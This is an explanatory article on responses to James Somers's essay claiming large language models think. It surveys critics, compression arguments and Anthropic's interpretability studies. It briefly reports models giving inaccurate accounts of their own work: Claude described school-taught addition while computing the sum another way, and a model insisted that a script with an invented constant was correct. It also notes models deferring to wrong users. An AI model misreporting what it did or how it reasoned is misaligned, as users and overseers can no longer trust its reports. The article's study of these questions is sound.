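# Reactions to and criticism of James Somers's claim that large language models think

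## What did Somers argue, and who responded?

"The Case That A.I. Is Thinking" is an essay by the American programmer and writer James Somers about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, understand what they talk about. The New Yorker published it online on 3 November 2025 and in print in the 10 November issue, under the title "Open Mind". Somers argues that the models do understand, and that understanding is a kind of thinking, but that they have no conscious experience. The essay was submitted to the programmers' forum Hacker News the day it went online, according to the mirror site frontpage. Few people have since responded to Somers by name, and most of those who did liked the essay. Much of the sharper criticism that bears on his claim comes from writers who were already debating the same question.

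A large language model is a neural network, which uses a huge set of adjustable numbers to turn input text into a prediction. During training, software splits an enormous quantity of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and repeatedly feeds the network a stretch of them. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. If the text is "water boils at a hundred degrees", a network that gave "degrees" a probability of 0.6 incurs a penalty of about 0.5, while one that gave it 0.01 incurs a penalty of about 4.6. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the network's numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. To produce an answer, the finished model predicts a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Companies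 also train the network further on example conversations and ratings of its replies to turn it into a usable assistant.

This procedure determines what the network has to predict but not how it does so, and people have drawn very different conclusions from the fluent results. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, William Rapaport (2026) sorts some of these people by their attitude to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Some think the models have passed and are therefore showing signs of intelligence or thought. Others agree that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and a third group denies that they have passed. Somers is closest to the first group, though he does not base his argument on conversation alone.

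### The argument

Somers is a professional programmer who writes about technical subjects for a general audience. Matter's profile *James Somers* lists work in The Atlantic, MIT Technology Review and The New Yorker. His earlier New Yorker piece, "A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft", was about AI's effect on programming. The new essay opens with how he changed his mind about large language models. He says he used to take comfort in the idea that they had little to do with real intelligence, but then began using them at work for fear of falling behind. He first asked them things he would otherwise have looked up, then gave them small self-contained problems, and eventually handed over the sort of programming he had spent his career learning to do. In the same passage, he discloses that his employer, a trading firm, has investments in and partnerships with AI companies, including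 Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

Somers also tells a story from outside programming, which Med Kharbach retells in *Does AI Think and Understand?*. Somers's friend Max found the children's sprinkler at a playground switched off. He photographed the tangle of pipes and valves and asked ChatGPT-4o for help. The model identified a backflow preventer, a common part of irrigation systems, and pointed out a yellow valve that probably controlled the flow. Max turned the valve and the water came on. The story is weak evidence, since it describes one success with standard plumbing and doesn't show how often such advice is wrong. Somers uses it to ask what understanding the pipes would have added if the model was only stringing words together.

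Somers takes his account of understanding from Eric Baum, whose 2003 book *What Is Thought?* equates understanding with compression, or storing data in less space by capturing its regularities. He draws on the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's idea that thinking is fundamentally recognition, or seeing a situation as an example of a type. He points out that the models' workings resemble a theory of human memory that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988, and that researchers at Anthropic who examined the activity inside Claude have reported recognisable concepts there and chains of computation that connect them. Somers also interviewed neuroscientists, including Doris Tsao and Jonathan Cohen, who think their field may be able to learn something from the models about how brains work.

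Readers can reject one part of this argument and still accept another. Someone who rejects Baum's equation could still find the research on Claude hard to explain as mere word-shuffling. Another reader could accept every finding about Claude but deny that what it does amounts to understanding, because they think understanding requires experience or a body.

Somers hedges a good deal. He states his main reservation flatly, writing, "I do not believe that ChatGPT has an inner life". He concedes that models invent plausible falsehoods, defer to users who are wrong and fail at simple puzzles, and that they learn differently from brains. He also dismissed as science fiction a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI systems would surpass Nobel laureates by 2027. That judgement looks less safe after a year of fast progress. The essay ends with the worry, in Kharbach's summary,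 that a full explanation of thinking might be both science's greatest triumph and its most dangerous discovery.

### Newport and the blogs

The most considered direct response is friendly. Cal Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, calls the essay "thoughtful and illuminating". Newport is a computer scientist at Georgetown University who also writes for The New Yorker. He reads Somers as starting from an existing definition of thinking, the use of a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen, and then finding from experts that next-token prediction resembles it. (He notes that Jeff Hawkins made a similar case about the brain in *On Intelligence*, in 2004.)

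Newport is mainly concerned with how people should argue about AI, and he contrasts Somers with the biologist Bret Weinstein, who had discussed language models on Joe Rogan's podcast. Newport accepts Weinstein's initial comparison, that a model learns the meaning of words from exposure to text much as a baby learns language from the talk around it. But Weinstein went on to say that the model runs little experiments to discover what to say if it wants certain things to happen. He also reasoned that AI will become conscious at some point nobody can identify, as babies do. Newport calls this thinking pre-modern because Weinstein, unlike Somers, did not first look at how the models work inside. In Newport's view, Weinstein made up a story to explain the behaviour he saw and drew conclusions from the story, much as people once attributed lightning to the gods and decided to offer sacrifices.

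Newport is praising a method, and he does not ask whether compression is enough for understanding or how strong the evidence from the research on Claude is, so his approval gives Somers's conclusion little independent support. He is also bolder than Somers about consciousness. He points out that a trained model is a fixed network, with no ongoing computation of its own and no model of the world that it can update, and concludes that it "certainly" cannot be conscious. He is right about the network, but his conclusion follows only if consciousness requires that sort of updating, which he doesn't argue for. His remark that a model does not plan is also too sweeping, since Anthropic's researchers had reported in March 2025 that Claude, when writing rhyming verse, chooses a rhyme before composing the line that leads up to it.

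Some of Newport's readers disagreed with him in the comments. One thought Newport had held loose podcast talk to a standard of precision that Weinstein never intended. This reader added that a model working as an agent, with its outputs fed back to it as inputs in a loop, does something close to running little experiments, with no consciousness involved. Another reader compared people to the models, saying that anyone given the words "the hills are alive with the sound of" thinks of the next word without trying.

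Kharbach is also sympathetic, but he agrees with less of Somers's argument than he seems to. He grants that AI reasons, in the sense of working through a problem step by step, and proposes calling this "synthetic cognition." But he denies that it thinks as people do, because human thought has a texture that the machine lacks, which he describes with Somers's phrase "Joycean inner monologue." As Newport reports the passage, Somers used the phrase to complain that picturing thought as a conscious monologue has muddled people's attempts to understand what the machines do. Kharbach therefore judges the models by a standard that Somers had given reasons to drop, and he does not say what is wrong with those reasons.

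Other bloggers simply recommended the piece. In a short post on 4 November, software developer Manton Reece (2025) called it excellent and said it captured both the fear that people "aren't that special" and a sense of what might be possible.

### The Hacker News thread

Nearly all of the direct response to the essay, by volume, is in a Hacker News discussion of roughly 145,000 words. In the opening comment, a programmer says he has watched models reason their way to the causes of bugs so often that he is "in absolutely no doubt that they are thinking". He treats consciousness as a separate and less settled matter. The first person to reply calls this lazy, arguing that "thinking" developed as a word for what humans, and to a lesser extent animals, do, and that the argument will go round in circles until somebody analyses the concept.

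Some participants want a new word for what the models do, and suggest "synthetic thought" or "thunking". One would treat human thought as sacred on principle and anything that mimics it as a tool. Another says that worms think, so computers may too. A Hacker News commenter quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether a computer can think to asking whether a submarine can swim, and the replies turn to English and Russian grammar. Two users, roadside_picnic and pegasus, then argue at length over whether human thought exceeds what any computer could do. The first demands one example of a person solving a problem that is provably beyond computation. The second cites the physicist Roger Penrose, who has written two books arguing that it does, and admits that neither side has hard evidence.

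Very little of the thread is about what Somers wrote, though commenters sometimes reach his argument by accident. One proposes measuring intelligence by how much a system can work out from how little information, and concludes that language models have hardly any because they need vast amounts of text. Another replies that this is a measure of compression, and that the models "pass with flying colours" because they are small compared with the text they learned from. This link between intelligence and compression is the central idea of Somers's essay, but neither commenter mentions him or Baum.

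Elsewhere, a participant objects to people who see a surface likeness between model and mind and infer that the two are the same. In this participant's view, researchers should work out how the machine does something, neuroscientists should independently work out how the brain does it, and only then should anyone compare the two. The sprinkler story is open to this objection, but the comparison with Kanerva's theory of memory is much less so, because Kanerva was trying to explain human memory decades before these models existed.

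Other commenters offer tests instead of definitions. paxys would be impressed by a model that disagreed when it should, had long-term goals of its own and did something unprompted. BeetleB replies that a model recently disagreed with him too firmly. It had invented a constant in a script, and when he reported the error, it insisted that the script was correct and told him to check his installation. paxys considers this the same defect in reverse, with one model instructed to agree and another to stand firm. A third user objects that a single model can do both, depending on the circumstances.

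About a month later, Somers returned to the forum with a link to a New Yorker newsletter about the essay, in an exchange that frontpage preserves. He wrote that the first thread had produced "more heat than light, possibly", and asked people to read the whole piece and comment on specific parts of it. Only a handful replied, and they went back to the general question of whether models think. One, emtel, argued that sceptics rely too much on the word "just". Even if a model "just" picks the most likely next token, emtel wrote, it matters how it picks, and one way would be to think. Another, _wire_, replied that nobody concludes a book is thinking when a reader uses its index to find somebody's stored thought, and asked what a language model does that a book does not. Somers's essay contains a possible answer that nobody in the exchange raised, which is that a compressed model has to reconstruct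 what it did not store, while a book gives back only what was printed in it.

Somers does not appear to have replied to the substance of any objection, so the caveats in his essay are the nearest thing to an answer from him. His recent blog posts concern other things. *The paper computer* (Somers, 2026) is about handling email with pen and paper, but it starts from the premise that "we have actually good AI", which suggests that he has not changed his mind.

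### The sceptics he named

Somers named several opponents in his essay: the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web; the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*; and the journalist Tyler Austin Harper. None of them appears to have answered him. Harper had written in The Atlantic in June 2025 that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". The Argument rebuked Harper in a column, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, and begged him in the subtitle to download Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Somers had changed his own mind in a similar way, by using the models to write software.

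Since the essay came out, Emily Bender (2026) has restated her position in an encyclopedia entry, *Artificial Intelligence*, dated January 2026 and published that June. She maintains that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing device from the start. Developers say their models reason, but she proposes that the system models how word forms are distributed in text and repeatedly outputs likely next words, and that the people who test it interpret the result as reasoning. She adds that the brain-as-computer comparison is a metaphor, and that earlier generations explained the nervous system by comparing it to hydraulic machinery, the piano and telephone wiring.

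Bender's arguments apply to some parts of Somers's case better than others, though she did not address them to him. Her alternative explanation is aimed at people who infer abilities from test scores, and it is strongest against the sprinkler story and the programming anecdotes, where an onlooker also judges the model by its output. It is weaker against research that traces how a model arrives at an output, because a system that predicts likely words might still do so by reasoning. Bender also warns that discussions of artificial intelligence risk becoming incoherent without a working definition. Somers gave one for understanding, but most of the people who argued under his headline ignored it.

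## Does the claim depend on how "thinking" is defined?

The claim depends partly on the definition, which affects whether a computer could ever think. Somers chose two definitions under which one could, but neither guarantees that today's language models do. Douglas Hofstadter, who supplied one of the definitions, long denied that AI systems met it.

The first definition comes from Eric Baum, whose book Somers summarises as "understanding is compression, and compression is understanding". Somers illustrates this with a straight line of best fit through a plot of people's shoe sizes against their heights. Two numbers, the line's slope and intercept, summarise the whole plot and let you predict the shoe size of somebody you never measured. On this view, the brain does something similar with sights and sounds. A baby guesses where food will go when it hits the floor, the connections between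 the baby's neurons change when the guess is wrong, and over time those connections form a compressed model of the world.

Hofstadter defines thinking as "seeing as". You see a scrawl as the letter A, whatever the handwriting. A chess grandmaster looks at a board and sees a weak bishop, and someone in a meeting sees it as a case of the emperor's new clothes. Each case depends on the relevant concept coming to mind at the right moment, usually without conscious effort.

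Both definitions concern what a system does with information, and neither includes experience, a body or a purpose. A reader who thinks one of those is essential will feel that Somers won the argument by how he defined thinking, though I don't think that is quite fair to him.

Baum published his definition in 2003 and Hofstadter developed his over decades, both to explain human thought. Hofstadter's definition can also rule a system out. In 2018 he wrote that Google Translate and similar systems still lacked understanding. GPT-4 changed his mind in 2023, but he did not have to change his theory.

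A more damaging complaint is that the definitions are too broad. A line of best fit compresses data, but few people would say it understands what the data describe. Software that reads handwritten digits can recognize a scrawl as a 7, but few would say it thinks. A defender can coherently answer that understanding comes in degrees and that the line has a little of it. But then we learn little from the claim that language models understand unless we also know how much they understand.

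### Judging by appearances

One commenter in the Hacker News thread wanted an analysis of "thinking" before anyone applied the word to machines. Another replied that nobody has a more rigorous definition than "it looks like it's thinking", and that because people credit each other with thought on that basis, it is a mistake to demand more of a model. A third compared the sceptics to people who watch a UFO cross the sky by manipulating gravity and complain that it isn't really flying.

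The reply is right about everyday practice, since nobody checks a colleague against a definition of thinking. But the same behaviour can be weaker evidence of thinking in a chatbot than in a colleague. You know that you think, and your colleague has the same kind of brain. Developers train chatbots to produce humanlike text, so you would expect it from them whether or not they think.

Bender traces this difficulty to Alan Turing, who in 1950 set aside the question "Can machines think?" because answering it would require defining "machine" and "think." He replaced it with his imitation game, which is played through typed conversation. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist by using simple rules to turn the user's statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Bender argues that people understand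 language by working out what its author must have meant, so they imagine a mind behind any fluent text. If she is right, talking with a machine is a poor way to test whether it thinks.

The participant who proposed "synthetic thought" as a placeholder wanted the term because, in their view, some parties have an interest in confusing human thought with whatever the models do. A separate term might prevent some misunderstandings, but somebody would still have to say what synthetic thought lacks. If the answer is experience, Somers already agrees that the models lack it.

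Adrian de Wynter makes the demand for clear criteria more formally in a June 2026 paper, *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026). De Wynter built and trained a simple neural network inside Age of Empires II, a strategy game, and argues that any sufficiently powerful medium, including LEGO and the Greater Boston Area, could appear to have the same attributes as a language model. De Wynter also argues that unless researchers set explicit ways to measure an attribute such as understanding, their conclusions will be circular or uninformative, whether they affirm the attribute or deny it. Someone who thinks understanding is a matter of computation can accept the LEGO example, absurd as the machine would be. The point about measurement is harder for Somers to answer, because he defines understanding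 but gives no way to measure it.

### What a small file proves

Baum's definition at least suggests measuring how far a system has compressed its data. Ted Chiang had connected compression with understanding in his 2023 essay "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web". As Somers recounts, Chiang imagined a file of millions of sums and observed that a calculator program would replace it far better than a zip file could. The "greatest degree of compression", Chiang wrote, comes from understanding what the text is about.

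A table of the sums of every two numbers from 0 to 999 has 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, entries. The largest sum is 1,998, so each entry needs 11 bits and the table takes up about 1.4 megabytes. A program that adds two numbers needs a few dozen characters, or perhaps a few hundred if it has to spell out how to carry digits. It reproduces every entry and also gives the right answer to 1,000 + 1,000, which isn't in the table.

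But you could also shrink the table by keeping only the sums of multiples of ten, which leaves 100 × 100, or 10,000, entries. To add two numbers, you round both down and look up the sum, so 347 + 586 becomes 340 + 580 and you get 920 instead of 933. The new table is a hundredth of the size of the old one, and its answers are never off by more than 18, but they are wrong 99 times out of 100. This is lossy compression, which throws away detail and keeps something that looks about right, as a JPEG does with a photograph.

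A fairer comparison counts the corrections needed to recover the original exactly. Statisticians call this the minimum description length principle, which one Hacker News commenter mentioned. The corrections to the small table range from 0 to 18 and average about four bits each.

| Method | Stored | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 1,375 KB | none | 1,375 KB |
| Multiples of ten only | 14 KB | about 504 KB | about 518 KB |
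| Program | under 1 KB | none | under 1 KB |

Language models fit this scheme. If you take the logarithm in the training penalty to base 2, the penalty is the number of bits needed to correct the network at that point. A token that the network gave a probability of 0.6 takes about 0.7 bits, and one that it gave 0.01 takes about 6.6. So training a network to predict text is training it to compress text, and this is the solid part of Somers's argument.

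But the saving can come from general rules, memorised phrases or rough resemblances, and its size doesn't show how much came from each. Another Hacker News commenter argued that because the models are smaller than their training data, they "must have learned an internal algorithm". That doesn't follow, as the table of tens shows, at least if the commenter meant the algorithm that generated the data. Chiang's claim is limited in the same way, because he says that understanding gives the best compression, not that all good compression involves understanding.

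New problems are a better test. Chiang pointed out in 2023 that GPT-3 nearly always added two-digit numbers correctly but got only about a tenth of five-digit problems right, so it had evidently not learned to carry. Models have improved greatly since. *Contra Chiang on Machine Consciousness*, a reply to his later work, argues that anyone who relied on the JPEG comparison would have been badly placed to foresee gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and new mathematical proofs. These results are good evidence against the comparison, because a new proof can't be a degraded copy of one in the training data. But this evidence concerns what the models can do and doesn't depend on the size of the file.

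### The DeepSeek figure

Somers says that DeepSeek, a leading open model from the Chinese company of the same name, is one six-hundredth the size of its training data, and calls it a distillation of the internet that fits on a laptop. He doesn't show the calculation, and DeepSeek's own numbers suggest much less compression.

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 671 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). At four bytes per token, which is about average for English, the training text comes to about 59 terabytes. At one byte per parameter, as in the version DeepSeek released, the model comes to 0.67 terabytes, so the ratio is about 88 to 1. Storing each parameter in two bytes would halve the ratio to 44, and storing it in half a byte would double it to 176. A ratio of 600 would require tokens that average about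 27 bytes or a model of about 100 gigabytes. Somers may have been counting raw data that the company filtered out before training, or thinking of one of the smaller models DeepSeek released for ordinary computers.

The correction doesn't weaken his broader point much. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. At that rate, 59 terabytes of text would still take up about 7 terabytes after perfect compression, eleven times the size of the model. So the model can't be looking up its answers in a complete copy of its training text. But it must also have lost most of the detail, which is what Chiang meant by "blurry". A ratio of 88 is also slightly lower than the ratio reached by compressing the table of tens, which didn't require learning to add.

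### Human words for software

Some critics object to the vocabulary itself. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, list "think", "recognize" and "understand" among the words that misleadingly present software as human. The list covers Somers's claim and both of his definitions, though the paper is not a reply to him. Bender and Inie borrow an argument from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about "wishful mnemonics". McDermott wrote that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question. The researcher should instead call it "G0034" and see whether he can convince anybody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

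The exercise is useful for reading Somers's account of the playground sprinkler, where he writes that the model "built up a sense of the situation" and composed its response with ideas "in mind" (he put the latter phrase in quotation marks himself). In the spirit of G0034, you would say that the network converted a photograph and a question into a list of numbers, that this list activated others related to it, and that text about a valve came out. Somers's wording presupposes that the model thinks. But McDermott allowed researchers to use such a word if they could justify it, and Somers tries to justify "thinking" by defining it and then citing research on what happens inside Claude. Bender and Inie make an assumption too, stating without argument in their piece that these systems are "fundamentally different from human cognition".

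Their practical case is stronger. They argue that human terms can encourage people to trust a system too much and can hide the responsibility of the people who built it. They suggest describing what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". Someone who accepts Somers's whole argument could still follow that advice when writing instructions for a medical chatbot, and the harm a word does is not evidence that it is false.

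Tyler Austin Harper's objection is that models produce text "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word comes next. This objection holds only if guessing can't involve thinking, and Somers's case is that guessing well enough may require it. The careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours answered a similar argument about consciousness in *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness*, and its reply also works against Harper. It points out that you could describe a person as just neurons transmitting signals one after another, but nobody would conclude that people aren't conscious.

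A columnist for The Argument instead denies that modern chatbots are simply next-token predictors. The columnist installed a version of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, that had been trained only to predict text, and asked it who was president in 1880. It continued the sentence with an invented history of a president who resigned. Today's chatbots have had further training, so they answer the question, and will do so in iambic pentameter if asked. They can also produce deliberately improbable text.

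One reader of the column objected that this later training only shifts the predictions. A tuned model does still assign probabilities to possible next tokens, but the columnist is right that they no longer estimate what would come next on the internet. The GPT-2 demonstration exaggerates the difference, though, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards as well as untuned, and the columnist admits that it is a very weak predictor.

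This defence of the models fits poorly with Somers's argument. The Argument attributes almost all of their intelligent behaviour to what happens after next-token training, whereas Somers attributes their understanding to the compression that this training forces on them. The reader who sided with Harper insisted that nearly all the information in a model comes from next-token training, which fits Somers's argument much better.

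### Objections about consciousness

Chiang (2026) returned to the subject in *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, where he asks whether Claude might be conscious and answers, "No. Absolutely not." He points out that when a model writes a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, nobody thinks it has brought either man back to life. He argues that a conversation between a user and a helpful chatbot is the same kind of fiction, except that a real person types the user's lines. In a passage that Language Log quotes, he adds that being open to the idea that a language model is conscious is like being open to the idea that a Microsoft Word document is conscious.

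80,000 Hours disputes all this, noting for instance that a text file doesn't compute anything. Somers's claim doesn't depend on who is right, since he denies that ChatGPT has an inner life. The Caesar example may even support him, because a novelist who writes good dialogue for Caesar has to keep track of what Caesar knows and wants. The character being fictional has no bearing on how well the novelist understands him.

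Other parts of Chiang's essay do apply to Somers's claim. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, had suggested that Claude might tell someone grieving for a dog that it has no direct personal experiences but does understand. Chiang replies that it doesn't, and that a search engine would serve the person better by leading them to people who do. Somers's definition seems inadequate here, because a model could compress everything ever written about grief, and predict how a bereaved person will feel next month, without having what most people mean by understanding grief. He could answer that he only meant a grasp of what is going on, but that kind of understanding is more useful for plumbing and code than for consoling someone.

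Chiang also calls the models "intrinsically ungrounded from reality". Somers partly agrees, writing that "maybe truly understanding the world requires participating in it". Neither Baum's definition nor Hofstadter's, as he presents them, requires this, so if Somers holds that view, he needs a third definition.

Chiang argues that nothing in a video of an astronaut orbiting Alpha Centauri could convince him it was real, because faking the video is so much easier than getting there. He thinks the same of a conversation with a machine that seems conscious. 80,000 Hours agrees that text alone can't settle whether a model is conscious. The argument is weaker against the claim that models understand, because somebody can check whether a model has fixed a bug, while a fake expression of feeling can match a sincere one word for word.

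### Hofstadter's letter

Hofstadter is Somers's most valuable source, but he has also harshly criticized chatbot prose. "They do things that are very much like thinking," he told Somers. "You could say they are thinking, just in a somewhat alien way." Yet in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, reprints a letter in which Hofstadter tells a correspondent that the chatbot passages they sent contain nothing resembling "genuine reflection, genuine thinking".

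The reprint of the letter is undated. Hofstadter mentions getting dozens of similar emails "in the past year or two", which suggests he wrote it in 2024 or later. He could have written it before or after he spoke to Somers, so it may not be a retraction.

The two statements are also about different things. Hofstadter spoke to Somers about what the models can do, and Somers mentions translation, analogy and generalisation. In the letter, Hofstadter was judging text about recursion and awakening, which he thought the models had regurgitated from science fiction. A system could be good at analogies and still write nonsense about having awakened.

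In the letter, Hofstadter doesn't separate thinking from consciousness as Somers does. He refers to a piece he wrote on what he would count as evidence of "genuine thinking and consciousness" in a computer, as though the two went together. He also says that being an "I" involves experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy and the fear of death. Somers can fairly cite him for the view that the models do something like thinking, but less easily for the view that real thinking needs no inner life.

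## How much do findings from inside the models show?

Researchers can alter concepts and intermediate steps inside a language model and predict how its answer will change. This is good evidence against the idea that the models merely shuffle words, at least for the narrow tasks studied. The resemblance between the models and Pentti Kanerva's theory of memory is much weaker evidence, and Somers wonders whether it moved him too easily.

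### The Golden Gate Bridge

Somers mentions a chocolate-cake recipe in which Claude listed "1/4 cup dry fog" and "1 cup warm seawater" after researchers at Anthropic amplified one pattern of activity inside the model. A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for meaningful combinations of neurons. They recorded the activity halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet and trained a second network to rebuild it from a small selection of patterns, or features. The largest version of this second network had about 34 million features and used fewer than 300 for an average token. The rebuilt activity accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the original.

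One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the second network only on text. Anthropic reports that the feature was also active on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. When the researchers turned the feature up, Claude brought the bridge into nearly everything. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, which announced a 24-hour public demonstration, stresses that nobody had told the model to pretend or trained it on extra text.

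So the feature influences what Claude writes. But fog and seawater often appear in writing about the bridge, so a system that only associated words could mention them too. The feature's response to pictures and foreign scripts is better evidence that Claude has a concept of the bridge, because those inputs have little in common except what they depict or describe.

The feature's name may also be too neat. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes posted online, objects that the feature is usually active on material unrelated to the bridge, and that the name fits only its strongest responses. Templeton and colleagues themselves report weaker responses to other bridges and monuments. This makes it less clear what the feature represents, but it doesn't change the result of turning it up.

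### A capital, a rhyme and a sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another. They built a more readable stand-in for the model from 30 million features and used it to map which features promoted which. They treated each map as a hypothesis and tested it by altering the same features in Claude itself.

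For example, Claude correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which then combined with features for capitals, so Claude was not relying only on a memorised answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The answer depended partly on features for Texas, which the prompt never named, though you can still describe this as predicting a likely next word, as Emily Bender would.

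The rhyming experiment began with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's next line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. They had expected Claude to improvise and choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

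The researchers then altered the plan by suppressing "rabbit", and Claude wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They also tried suppressing both candidates and adding a feature for "green" at each token in turn. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced the middle of the line by promoting the word "like", which introduced a comparison. Suppressing them changed that wording.

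In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" and report that Claude ended the line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. After a line ending in "fall", it wrote "And all the world is wet and green", which spoils the rhyme but makes sense. (One of the lines they list as a success ends in "hare", so the scoring may have been a little generous.)

Somers uses this result to answer the old criticism that a model can't plan because it produces one token at a time. One good example is enough to refute the claim that a model can't plan, though this plan covers a single line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Claude doesn't always plan or their tools missed some of the plans.

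In the addition experiment, Claude's account of its method didn't match what it had done. To add 36 and 59, it estimated that the sum was near 92 and, at the same time, used a memorised table to determine that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together these results gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

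Lindsey and colleagues explain that Claude learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. This is a problem for anyone who takes a model's written reasoning as proof of how it thinks, as the programmer who opened the Hacker News thread did. People can't report how they recognise a face either, so the finding is less of a problem for Somers, who considers understanding mostly unconscious.

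Claude also used its addition features where nobody had asked for a sum. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it predicted the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. Ted Chiang had contrasted a calculator program with a file of stored sums. Claude seems to resemble both, since it applies a small memorised table very generally.

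In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that such findings make it increasingly hard to maintain that the models merely imitate, but only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. They add that, unlike people, models run several different kinds of mechanism in parallel, as Claude did with its sum.

Lindsey and colleagues describe serious limits to their method. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those cases, they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their stand-in is an imperfect copy of Claude. It also takes as given how Claude moves information between tokens, so it misses any step that works by redirecting that flow. The figure of a quarter measures how often the method works, not how often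 Claude reasons, so nobody knows how typical the published examples are.

### Kanerva's memory

Somers learned of the link to Kanerva from an interview with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who also co-wrote both studies of Claude. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) had worked out the link at Harvard in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*.

Kanerva's model gives each memory and each neuron an address, a long string of 0s and 1s. It stores a copy of each memory in every neuron whose address differs from the memory's in at most a set number of digits. To recall something, it starts from a cue, which may be damaged, and averages the contents of all the neurons within the same distance of the cue. Memories with addresses near the cue have copies in many of those neurons, so they dominate the average.

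A memory's weight therefore depends on how many possible neuron addresses are close to both the memory and the cue. The table gives this number for 64-digit addresses and a limit of five differences, one of the settings Bricken and Pehlevan consider.

| Digits in which memory and cue differ | Possible neuron addresses near both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,303,633 |
| 2 | 1,274,786 |
| 4 | 231,076 |
| 6 | 36,022 |
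| 8 | 4,102 |
| 10 | 252 |
| 12 | 0 |

At first, the number falls by a factor of about six for every two extra digits of difference, which is close to exponential decline. It then falls faster and reaches zero.

Attention, the operation at the heart of a transformer, also retrieves things by similarity. The network computes a key and a value for each earlier token and a query for the current one, all of them lists of numbers. It then takes an average of the values in which token *i* has the weight

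wᵢ = exp(β kᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(β kⱼ·q)

Here kᵢ·q measures how well the key kᵢ matches the query q, and β controls how strongly the best matches dominate. The query corresponds to Kanerva's cue, the key to a memory's address, and the value to the memory's content.

To connect the two, suppose every key and query has length 1. A difference of D out of n digits then corresponds to D = (n/2)(1 − k·q). If a memory's weight declines as exp(−cD), substituting for D gives a constant times exp(β k·q), with β = cn/2. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels the constant and leaves the attention formula.

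The approximation needs vectors of equal length and a suitable β. It is accurate only for the closest memories, but these carry nearly all the weight. Ordinary transformers don't fix the lengths of their keys and queries, but they have a normalising step with a similar effect. Bricken and Pehlevan examined a translation model that does fix these lengths. Its values of β were between 10 and 25, within the range that would suit Kanerva's memory for tasks such as handling damaged cues. Their indirect estimates for GPT-2 broadly agreed. Bricken and Pehlevan couldn't account for transformers' stacked layers of attention, because the later layers have to learn their own keys and values, whereas Kanerva's addresses are known in advance.

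This mathematics is weak evidence about whether a trained model thinks. A transformer uses the same attention formula before training, when it produces gibberish. Other researchers had already connected attention with Hopfield networks, another model of memory, so the match isn't unique to Kanerva's model. The part of the brain that best fits his design is the cerebellum, known mainly for coordinating movement, whereas Jonathan Cohen, a neuroscientist Somers interviewed, compared language models to the neocortex.

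The Hacker News commenter who wanted researchers to understand the machine and the brain separately before comparing them likened skipping those steps to belief in sympathetic magic, where things that look alike are supposed to share powers. That is unfair to Bricken and Pehlevan, who compared two procedures and stated where they don't match. But Kanerva's account of the brain is still a theory, so a procedure that matches it may not match the brain. At most, the result shows that transformers can retrieve things by similarity, which Hofstadter's "seeing as" requires. The objection doesn't apply to the experiments on Claude, because they don't rely on likeness to a brain.

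### Looking for the rhyme elsewhere

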